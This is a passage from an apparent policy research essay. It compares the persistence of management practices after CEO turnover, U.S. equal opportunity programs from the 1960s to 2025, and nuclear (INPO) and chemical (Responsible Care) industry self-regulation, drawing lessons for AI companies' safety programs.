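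Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that executives cause these differences. A board that wants lower costs may hire a chief executive known for cutting them, but another chief executive would then have made the cuts too. To separate the two possibilities, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at departures that the company had not chosen. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), used deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements in a sample of 8,615 companies. Investment, debt, growth and profitability changed no more than usual after such departures, while policies changed by unusually large amounts after other departures.

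Fee and colleagues also argue that executives do not carry a style from one employer to the next, and that the standard statistical tests for such styles are unsuitable, but they do not conclude that leaders are irrelevant. Policies changed more when the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards pick new leaders partly for the changes they will make. If so, the reason a chief executive left is a better guide to what follows than the departure itself. A safety program backed by a chief executive would be in more danger if the board removed that executive for being too cautious than if the executive retired.

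None of these studies looked at safety programs. Corporate social responsibility, which covers voluntary efforts on issues such as the environment and working conditions, is somewhat closer to them, since it too can cost money without an obvious return. *Is Corporate Social Responsibility an Agency Problem?* (2015) examined 1,111 American companies and 599 forced chief executive departures between 1996 and 2005. Companies' social responsibility ratings did not change significantly after the departures. According to the paper, this suggests that the programs reflected what owners wanted rather than the chief executive's personal taste.

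In other studies, a new chief executive made a difference, sometimes for the better. *The Effect of CEOs' Turnover on the Corporate Sustainability Performance* followed 88 French public companies for 13 years and found better sustainability performance five years after a change of chief executive, especially when the new one came from outside the company. Fang, Tian and Hu (2024), in *Job-hopping executives and corporate social responsibility*, found a marked improvement when a company hired its chief executive from one with a strong record, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that executives leave their styles behind when they move. *A double-edged sword* linked interim chief executives at Chinese companies to less social responsibility activity but also to less irresponsible activity, so temporary leaders may just do less overall. Ratings are a crude measure of management practices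 because they may miss decoupling, the gap between a company's stated policies and what it does.

Health care research follows individual programs more closely. *Built to last?*, a review of why such programs continue or end, describes a project at 49 American community mental health sites. Within six years, 18 sites had ended their programs and another 8 had let theirs lapse and then restarted them. The 18 closures imply a yearly drop rate of about 7%, close to the Indian figure, although this rate counts whole programs. Barriers at these sites included budgets and the wider economy. *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment* cites an eight-year study of mental health practices in which leadership turnover appeared important, but how well a site had carried out a practice did not seem to predict whether it lasted. *Understanding pathways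 from implementation to sustainment* reports that 15 of 82 practices at the Veterans Health Administration ended permanently, mainly because staff could not keep doing the practice as designed. Lack of support from leaders was another reason.

### From weaving firms to AI companies

Indian plants dropped about half of the practices even though the practices had paid for themselves. AI companies might drop safety tests faster, since those tests may never pay for themselves. However, nobody outside the weaving firms required the practices or checked on them, whereas regulators, customers and journalists may notice when an AI company drops a public commitment. The Indian plants' rate of 7 to 8% a year is therefore neither a forecast nor a minimum for AI safety practices.

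The consultants who had installed the practices also judged in 2017 whether the plants still used them, which may have made the results look better than they were. The consultants' pessimistic guesses beforehand suggest that they didn't expect success, but a plant manager might still have wanted to please them.

The evidence about managers probably applies to AI companies better than the drop rate does. The nearest equivalent to a plant manager is the person who runs a safety team or decides whether a model has passed its tests. The departures of senior safety staff from OpenAI therefore count as manager changes, even though its chief executive stayed. The other common cause of dropped practices, directors with too little time, doesn't require anyone to leave. A chief executive busy raising money and building data centers may stop asking about test results without deciding that safety matters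 less.

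## Equal opportunity programs in American companies

Unlike the practices in the Indian weaving firms, American companies' equal opportunity programs began as a response to federal law. They kept spreading after the government cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, and sociologists attribute much of this to the specialists companies had hired to run them. Since 2023 the law has begun to push companies the other way, and several large ones have dropped or renamed programs. This legal pressure is a harder test of how well such staff can protect a practice than the earlier cut in enforcement was.

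### Vague laws and the people who interpreted them

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end racial discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson expanded Kennedy's order with Executive Order 11246. Neither president defined affirmative action, and the act did not define discrimination.

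According to Dobbin's *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), most managers at first did not think the act applied to their companies. Large military contractors took more notice because they could lose their contracts. Lockheed, which had just won a billion-dollar air force order, began changing its personnel practices at a factory in Georgia. About 300 companies eventually joined Plans for Progress, a group that pledged to end rules excluding Black, Latino and female workers and to recruit more widely.

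Enforcement became much stronger in the early 1970s. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose job tests screened out Black applicants without measuring skills the jobs required. The ruling meant that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate. In 1972 Congress allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, to bring lawsuits itself. Discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade. Federal contractors also had to write yearly plans with goals and timetables for hiring women and minorities, and the Labor Department could check their progress.

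Equal opportunity rules stayed vague, and courts kept changing their minds about quotas, job tests and other measures. Companies therefore hired people to track the law and guess how it would change. Personnel managers got most of this work, partly because lawyers disliked recommending measures no court had approved. They used tools they already had, such as advertising every vacancy, written performance evaluations and formal grievance procedures. Judges then looked at what leading companies did when deciding what counted as fair treatment, so personnel managers helped set the standard their employers had to meet. When the Supreme Court endorsed grievance procedures for sexual harassment in 1998, 95% of employers already had them.

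Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, contrast this with France, where the law tended to prescribe results. American law banned discrimination against disabled people in vague terms, while French law required employers to reserve 3% of jobs for them. French companies had less to interpret, and until the 1990s they did not develop internal rulebooks like the American ones.

Adoption figures come from different samples, but they all rise. *The Genealogy of Woke Capital*, a critical history in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, cites Dobbin's figures for written equal opportunity or affirmative action rules, which fewer than 20% of companies had in 1970 and nearly half had in 1980. In Dobbin and Sutton's sample, the first employers appointed an equal opportunity officer or opened an office in 1968, and 40% had one or the other by 1985. *The Civil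 Rights Revolution at Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021) reports that the number of personnel specialists grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, far faster than the workforce.

### How the programs survived the Reagan years

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 after promising to reduce regulation. His administration told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to bring fewer cases and halved the staff of the office that inspected federal contractors. If companies had kept their programs only because they feared the government, many would probably have dropped them then.

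Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, explain why that did not happen. Strong enforcement of unclear rules had led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists in the 1970s. These specialists became what the article calls an organizational constituency, a group inside the company with a stake in the programs. When enforcement weakened, they defended their work and collectively changed the argument for it through their professional networks. They had first sold the programs as a way to stay out of court, but now said that managing a diverse workforce well would make a company more efficient.

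This explanation involves both interests and beliefs. A specialist whose job depends on a program will probably defend it, but a chief executive looking for savings still needs a reason to listen. Abrahamson's fashion setters also give managers reasons, but they gain when a new technique replaces an old one, whereas the equal opportunity specialists gained by using a new argument to keep the old programs going.

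Dobbin and Sutton tested a closely related claim by asking 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia when they had opened offices for personnel, benefits, health and safety, equal opportunity and labor relations. The sample included companies, public agencies and nonprofits, all with at least 50 employees, and the answers covered 1955 to 1985. For each year, Dobbin and Sutton estimated how likely an employer without a given office was to open one, controlling for its size, age, industry, unions and links to lawyers and personnel associations.

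Employers opened equal opportunity, benefits and personnel offices faster after the new laws of the early 1970s, and they did not slow down after 1980. Labor relations offices, which no major new law affected, showed no general rise, which makes it less likely that organizations were just adding departments of every kind. Health and safety offices fit less well with the theory that new laws prompted these changes, since employers began opening them faster only after 1980, a decade after the health and safety law.

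No more than a handful of employers closed any one type of office. About 110 of the 279 employers had an equal opportunity office or officer in 1985. If another five had closed theirs over the previous five years, the yearly drop rate would be about 0.9%, compared with 20 to 28% for quality circles. The real rate may have been higher, because managers describing events from ten years earlier could easily forget an office that had closed. Organizations with personnel offices were also probably more likely to answer the survey. An earlier study that Dobbin and Sutton cite found that corporate affirmative action offices had fewer than two employees on average, so a company could keep the title while giving its holder little to do.

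Dobbin and Sutton also tested whether employers' characteristics were linked to their decisions to open offices. Before the new laws, 15 of these links were statistically significant, compared with six in the 1970s and one after 1980. They conclude that the offices had become normal management practice, which organizations adopted regardless of their needs. But the last period covers only five years, so real differences would have been harder to detect, and employers copying one another would produce the same pattern.

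### What companies kept and what they renamed

Companies handled two groups of programs differently in the 1980s. The first included job posting, performance evaluations and skills training, none of which mentions race or sex. Personnel experts had taken these practices from the standard personnel manual of the 1950s and presented them as protection against discrimination suits. In the 1980s they went back to calling them good management. The practices stayed much the same, and many human resources managers forgot their connection to civil rights law.

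The second group was visibly connected to race and sex, so it needed a new name as well as a new argument. Specialists began to describe equal opportunity programs as "diversity management". Some of this was only relabeling, but the content changed too. Diversity training drew on an older kind of sensitivity training, and "culture audits" drew on employee attitude surveys. Mentoring and networking programs for women and minorities had appeared in the 1970s, and companies revived them in the 1990s as part of diversity management.

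Dobbin notes that creating a profession to manage compliance also exposed compliance to management fads. Once the specialists had installed one set of programs, they looked for new things to try and borrowed ideas from academics and activists. Professional staff can therefore keep a field going for decades while replacing much of its content.

The timing suggests that the specialists did more to save the programs than the word "diversity" did. According to City Journal, management journals hardly discussed diversity before 1987. That year *Workforce 2000*, a report for the Labor Department, predicted that white men would soon make up only 15% of people entering the workforce. The prediction was wrong, but the report became a bestseller and gave diversity management its main business argument. By then the programs had survived six years of weaker enforcement. In a 1985 survey that City Journal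 cites from Dobbin, 95% of Fortune 500 companies said they would keep using numerical objectives for women and minorities even if the government stopped requiring them. In a 1986 survey, 90% planned no changes to their affirmative action programs and the other 10% planned to expand them. These were statements of intention, and few companies would have wanted to tell a surveyor that they planned to do less for women and minorities.

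### How much enforcement really weakened

The Reagan years are an imperfect test of whether equal opportunity programs can survive without enforcement, because employees could still sue under the Civil Rights Act. A president can redirect an agency much faster than he can replace the judges who hear those suits. The executive order also stayed in force, though only after a fight inside the administration.

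Critics of the order thought it pushed companies to discriminate against white men. Time's *Quota Fight* describes a draft amendment by White House aides that reflected this concern about "reverse discrimination". The Heritage Foundation's *Revising Executive Order 11246* also argued that hiring goals could act as ceilings, since a company that had met its goal could stop recruiting. Attorney General Edwin Meese pushed to revise the order from August 1985, and Labor Secretary William Brock opposed him. By December the White House was indicating that Reagan would leave the order alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Expected to Retain Affirmative Action Order*.

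Business groups took Brock's side. The Los Angeles Times' *Consensus for Fairness* quotes the National Association of Manufacturers, which wanted more flexibility but said the order had benefited the country. New York's chamber of commerce opposed government quotas but defended goals and timetables, which its members used as evidence and to measure their progress. *Affirmative Action and Business Deregulation* (1993) attributes large contractors' position partly to self-interest, since they thought uncertainty and lower standards might hurt them.

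The programs may also have survived because large contractors had already paid for their compliance systems and still faced lawsuits, so keeping the systems made sense even without a persuasive personnel department. This explanation is hard to separate from the personnel department's influence, because its specialists told executives how large the legal risk was and tended to exaggerate it. Dobbin and Kalev (2017), in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?*, also point to women's gains in management throughout this period, since women managers tended to back diversity programs.

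City Journal gives a less favorable account of the same history. It says the programs lasted because companies would not drop an entrenched practice after its original purpose had faded, and that companies came up with the business case afterward to justify it. It relies on the work of Dobbin and Sutton and of Meyer and Rowan. People who disagree about whether the programs were good for the country can therefore agree that the programs had become entrenched.

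### Programs that lasted and programs that worked

The programs' survival does not show whether they opened jobs to anyone. Kim, Kalev and Dobbin (2012), in *Progressive Corporations at Work*, report that companies made substantial progress in integrating their workforces through the 1970s, and that progress slowed in the 1980s as enforcement fell. Companies were still opening equal opportunity offices during the slowdown.

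*Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) compared compliance reviews with lawsuits as ways of enforcing the law. In a compliance review, federal officials examined a contractor's hiring and promotion practices and asked for changes. A contractor that refused could lose its government work. A lawsuit gave an employer a financial reason to stop discriminating but let it choose how. Kalev and Dobbin surveyed more than 800 workplaces about their reviews and lawsuits, and matched the answers to the yearly reports that larger employers file with the government on the race and sex of their workers. They tracked the shares of managers who were white women, Black women and Black men from 1971 to 2002.

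Both kinds of enforcement helped all three groups. Reviews had a larger effect than lawsuits, and reviews from the 1970s were still making a difference in the 1990s, probably because they had changed how companies routinely hired and promoted people. Reviews that began in the 1980s had smaller effects that faded sooner. The effects of lawsuits held steady when the administration changed. Inspections can thus create habits that last after the inspections end, provided that the inspectors are serious.

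Companies' own hiring goals also had some effect, even though nearly all companies missed them. Jonathan Leonard, an industrial relations scholar at Berkeley, found that the goals companies agreed to were far higher than what they later achieved, but were "not hollow promises". Companies that set higher goals saw more change. A company that falls short of its written policy has therefore not necessarily decoupled the policy from its work.

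*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which programs changed who became a manager. The researchers described it as the first systematic analysis of the question, published 42 years after the Civil Rights Act. It covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, for a median of 25 years each. The researchers compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, so that fixed characteristics, such as its industry, would not affect the results. They also controlled for changes in size, legal enforcement, the local labor market and other programs.

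| Program | Workplaces using it in 2002 | Change in the diversity of managers afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | Broad increase |
| Diversity training | 39% | No increase |
| Diversity committee or task force | 19% | Broad increase |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | 19% | No increase |
| Networking program | 19% | Modest change |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | Broad increase |
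| Mentoring program | 11% | Modest change |

The programs with the broadest results all made a particular person or group responsible for progress. Training, evaluations, networking and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had such a program. White women gained the most from the programs overall and Black men the least. The government data put every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so the study cannot show whether anyone reached the top. A company may also have appointed diversity staff because its leaders had just become more committed, and that commitment could explain some of the gains even when a workplace is compared with its own past.

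Later work, which Dobbin and Kalev summarize in their 2021 review, found worse results for diversity training and better results for mentoring. After a typical company required its managers to attend diversity training, the share of Black women in management fell by 10% in relative terms, which would take a share of 2% to about 1.8%. Mentoring programs preceded increases of 15% to more than 35% for several minority groups.

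Few workplaces in the 708-company study had ever ended a program, so ineffective programs were about as likely to last as effective ones. Diversity training was the most common program that the government did not require, and it had no measurable effect on the diversity of managers. Training is popular partly because it costs less than a diversity department, leaves the promotion system unchanged, and avoids the awkward questions a task force asks about particular decisions.

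Dobbin and Kalev's 2017 chapter argues that nobody knew which programs worked, so executives could not have chosen empty ones on purpose to look good, as Meyer and Rowan's theory might suggest they did. Women executives who sincerely wanted change promoted diversity training and did little for mentoring. Government lawyers settling discrimination cases also asked for measures that did not work. AI safety staff could make the same mistake, and would find it harder to correct, because prevented disasters are harder to count than managers from underrepresented groups.

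### The retreat since 2023

In the 1980s the government asked less of companies, but more recently it has begun to treat some diversity programs as illegal. In June 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling concerned universities, but it encouraged legal challenges to company programs. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which revoked the 1965 order that Reagan had left in place. The new order also required federal contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate antidiscrimination law. A false certification can bring heavy penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that courts may not demand extra proof from members of a majority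 group who sue for discrimination.

Supporters of these changes say that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals of every race and both sexes, and that group targets and restricted programs break it. Opponents say that discrimination against women and minorities continues, and that companies unsure what the law allows will drop lawful programs along with unlawful ones. That would be the opposite of what happened in the 1970s, when vague rules led companies to do more than the law clearly required.

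City Journal anticipated part of this before Trump returned to office. It argued that corporate diversity programs would persist even if the government dismantled its enforcement system, as they had under Reagan. It suggested that lawsuits from employees who objected to the programs might restrain companies where deregulation had not.

Several companies announced changes in January 2025, and their announcements mix abandonment with relabeling:

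- McDonald's stopped setting goals for the representation of different groups and renamed its diversity team the Global Inclusion Team.
- Target ended its three-year diversity goals and changed the name of its "supplier diversity" team to "supplier engagement".
- Meta closed its diversity team, gave the team's head a different job, and stopped requiring managers to consider a diverse set of candidates. It said it would replace its equity and inclusion training with programs on fair treatment for everyone.
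- Costco kept its programs, and more than 98% of the shareholder votes cast went against a proposal for a report on the risks of doing so.

Numerical goals were among the first things companies abandoned, although nearly all the large companies in the 1985 survey had said they would keep them. The new team names may be only relabeling, but it is rarely possible to tell from an announcement. Meta seems to have abandoned its team and partly relabeled its training.

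Four well-known companies are too few to estimate the rate at which companies drop these programs each year. Word counts would not give a reliable rate either. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to remove "diversity" from its annual report and job titles while continuing the work, so word counts would overstate how many programs had ended. A good estimate would require tracking the same companies over several years and checking what each program still does.

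The cause of the cuts is also uncertain. Many companies had expanded their diversity work in 2020 after the murder of George Floyd, so some of the programs they later cut were only a few years old. Fashion theory would predict that programs adopted in such a rush would fade once public attention moved on. But companies also faced new legal risks, activist campaigns and a new president at about the same time. McDonald's and Meta both cited the changing legal situation, though a company that had lost interest might also give that reason because it sounds more respectable.

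The legal change weakens the specialists' best argument. In the 1970s and 1980s they could tell chief executives that their programs were insurance against lawsuits. A company lawyer can now answer that a program which treats employees differently by race or sex may itself lead to a lawsuit or the loss of federal contracts. Lawyers left this work to personnel managers in the 1970s because they would not recommend untested remedies, but advising a company on what it can safely certify to the government is ordinary legal work. Also, only 11% of the workplaces in the 2002 figures had full-time diversity staff, and closing a small separate team is easy, as it was with quality circles.

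Human resources departments as a whole are in a much stronger position than diversity teams. Companies still have to obey the Civil Rights Act, so they need people who can show that hiring and promotion are fair. Job posting, written evaluations and grievance procedures apply to everyone and attract little political attention. They will probably outlast the diversity teams, for much the same reason they outlasted the phrase "equal opportunity" in the 1980s.

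The two episodes suggest that specialists can keep a program going after the government stops checking on it, but have much more trouble when the government starts to penalize it. AI safety staff would face the first situation if regulators lost interest in their work, and the second if a government began denying a company contracts because of its safety restrictions.

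## Safety self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Equal opportunity specialists worked for the companies whose behavior they were supposed to change. After two industrial disasters, the American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a program in which companies put pressure on one another instead. Both programs still exist, so neither was a short-lived fashion. The nuclear program has a strong reputation for making plants safer. The chemical program probably did not reduce pollution in its first decade, although it may have prevented accidents.

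### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, on the advice of a presidential commission, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard account of INPO's early years, takes its title from the operators' realization that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

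INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. A team looks at things like maintenance, radiation protection and how operators behave on shift, then tells the plant's managers what they do well and what they need to fix. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of other nuclear companies, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of peers whose opinions matter to it.

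A bad inspection can also cost money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that operators must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer uses INPO's inspections when deciding whom to cover and what to charge. A chief executive who got tired of INPO and wanted to leave would therefore have to replace the insurance as well.

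The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant or revoke its license, stands behind both. INPO mostly relies on peer pressure and rarely turns to the agency. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count two occasions when INPO shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, one of which led to a shutdown order.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

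Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test of this system. Many of the available details come from Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group critical of the industry. According to TMIA, INPO inspectors found 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of which concerned how staff did their work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company that nothing would improve until its leadership personally acknowledged the need for change. TMIA dates this warning to before the shutdown.

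On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both working reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down. TMIA reports that operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games, and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. In TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, Pate calls the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. INPO visited again in October and found little sign that the company had held its managers accountable.

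Trout, citing Rees, says INPO got one plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Trout doesn't name the company, but it was probably Philadelphia Electric.

In the Indian weaving firms, practices often ended because a new manager arrived. At Peach Bottom, managers could lose their jobs over bad practices, because the people who wanted better ones worked elsewhere and did not depend on those managers. Visitors from other plants may also notice the kind of drift that NASA's own staff missed before the Challenger accident. But INPO's inspections and warnings were not enough to fix Peach Bottom, which kept running badly until the regulator closed it.

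The regulator wasn't consistently strict either. In the mid-1980s the NRC had at least one inspector at every operating plant but no guidelines on when to shut one down. It closed a few plants and let others with similar problems keep running. According to POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a government watchdog group, the agency had dismissed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. INPO apparently needed a regulator that might punish bad plants, even if it didn't always do so.

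### What INPO achieved

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Severe accidents are a more direct measure of safety, but they are too rare to show much. In 1985 an NRC commissioner, quoted by POGO, said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. None happened, but if the estimate was right, the industry had about an even chance of that result without any improvement.

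The improvement also had causes other than INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners replaced equipment and closed some troubled plants. Owners also had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off. All the operators belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with nonmembers. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and considered the program a success. Interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on a company, but they can't show how many accidents it prevented.

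### Responsible Care and its early results

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a program that its members ratified in 1989 and that all of them had to join.

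The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did.

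These conditions favor decoupling, in which companies follow the codes only on paper. Some economists expected companies to join for the good publicity and then do as little as possible. Others thought that embarrassment in front of peers, new values and shared technical advice would improve behavior even without penalties.

King and Lenox tested this with the yearly reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that. Only 130 companies were in the program in 1990, but members owned about a third of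 the plants.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, and they did not catch up. After 1990, nonmembers' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to other companies in the same line of business. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly on this relative measure, but the difference could have been due to chance. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The evidence that members did worse is therefore uncertain, but no test gave evidence that the program made them improve faster.

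The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same ten years, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone would probably have made Responsible Care look like a success. INPO's good reputation depends on the same kind of comparison, which is a reason for caution about it.

### Why pollution and accidents gave different answers

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which could distort the comparison between members and non-members. A company that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined for advice or for protection from critics, and its slow progress would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this.

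They look for reasons a company might join that should not affect the plant under study. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates this with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the program becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure does not directly change emissions at Dow's Louisiana plant, so a change there is more likely to come from membership. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

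A study of 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar nonmember plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of average reductions. One possible reason is that membership gave companies some protection from outside pressure.

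The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. Their *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Member plants had more of these than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. But the economists estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the program, and that membership cut their accidents by about 69%.

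That figure deserves caution. It holds only if members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as nonmembers. The result also barely passes a lenient statistical test, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar nonmember plants, the estimated reduction fell from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.66.

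Still, both findings could be right, because companies had better reasons to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers want to avoid being hurt. Managers can often make a plant safer by paying more attention to safety, and Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals. On this reading, the program helped companies prevent accidents because that was already in their interest, but failed to cut pollution because the benefits went to other people.

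The reduction in accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar method for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and nonmembers. They suggest that the program may have helped only its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

Critics had doubted Responsible Care from the start. In 1992 a public interest group called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the program required them to disclose. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. In 1996 the association added voluntary reviews by industry peers, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for legal violations.

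The association announced a larger change in 2002. From 2005, every member would have to hire an accredited outside auditor to certify its management system. The first certifications were due by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes a government report that credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the program. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an association official told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes.

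*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with nonmembers before and after certification began, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, though it could have missed a modest improvement because serious accidents are rare.

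The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, but did not require the plant to emit less. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, suggests that certification may also have added little because the law already required most of what the program asked for. Government rules covered only 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988, but 75% by 2002.

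Outside certification may work in some cases. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others. The association had modeled its certification on that standard, but every Responsible Care member had to accept an auditor. A plant usually chooses whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, and those that volunteer may be more serious about improving.

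### Why INPO had more power over its members

Shared reputation explains why both industries created programs, but not why the programs differed, because both industries had the same problem. It can also lead companies to hide damaging information. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal such information about both. According to Trout, other nuclear companies pressed both sides to settle. King and Lenox make a related point about chemical companies, which were threatened by public anger about pollution. They note that a trade association can try to calm that anger without doing much about the pollution.

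Inspection matters more, but its value depends on what inspectors examine. INPO's teams watched operators at work, while Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems. Even good inspections were not enough at Peach Bottom, where the company knew about the problems and did not fix them.

The two programs probably differed most in the consequences for companies that ignored them. A nuclear company that ignored INPO could face higher insurance premiums, the contempt of its peers and a visit from the NRC, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care was only offered help. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate and penalize companies. Trout cites a similar argument, that the constant threat of stricter regulation has helped keep INPO effective. The accident results also fit this explanation, since Responsible Care seems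 to have worked best where the law and insurers already gave companies a reason to act.

Comparing only two programs cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they could not easily dismiss a serious accident at another plant as irrelevant to them. The evidence is also uneven because researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with nonmembers but could not do the same for INPO.

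A program could also last for reasons other than its effectiveness. Responsible Care kept going because companies had to take part to stay in their trade association, and it demanded little of them. Its membership rose from 130 companies to 160 in the years when King and Lenox found no benefit. INPO demanded much more of its members but also lasted, because the insurer required membership and the alternative was probably more government control.

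### Could AI developers do the same?

Some former AI company staff have called for AI labs to be run like nuclear plants, and researchers have made similar proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It notes the criticism that comparisons with nuclear weapons fail because AI lacks their clear physical limits, but argues that civilian power plants are a better model.

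The AI industry shares some features with each of the older ones.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | A few dozen | About 1,500 | Perhaps a dozen |
| Competition for the same customers | Little | Strong | Strong |
| What outsiders could see | Government inspectors worked at every plant | Plants reported toxic releases every year | Less, and less consistently |

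The small number of AI developers makes cooperation easier, because each can watch the others and has a lot to lose if the industry's reputation collapses. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", a disaster at one developer that would turn the public against all of them. Even well-meaning developers might need to check one another's judgment. If five developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 23% (1 − 0.95^5).

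Competition makes cooperation harder. When INPO began, most American utilities had their own territories and state regulators set their prices, so a company that shared a better maintenance method did not lose customers to the plant that copied it, and could often pass the cost of safety on to its customers. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival within weeks. It would also hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models, since they might learn how to build one. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

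Chemical companies competed with one another, so Responsible Care may be the better guide to what AI developers, who also compete, would do on their own. Trout expects competition to reduce everyday failures, such as made-up answers, because customers notice them. Competition gives developers much less reason to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Similarly, accidents cost chemical companies money, but pollution often did not.

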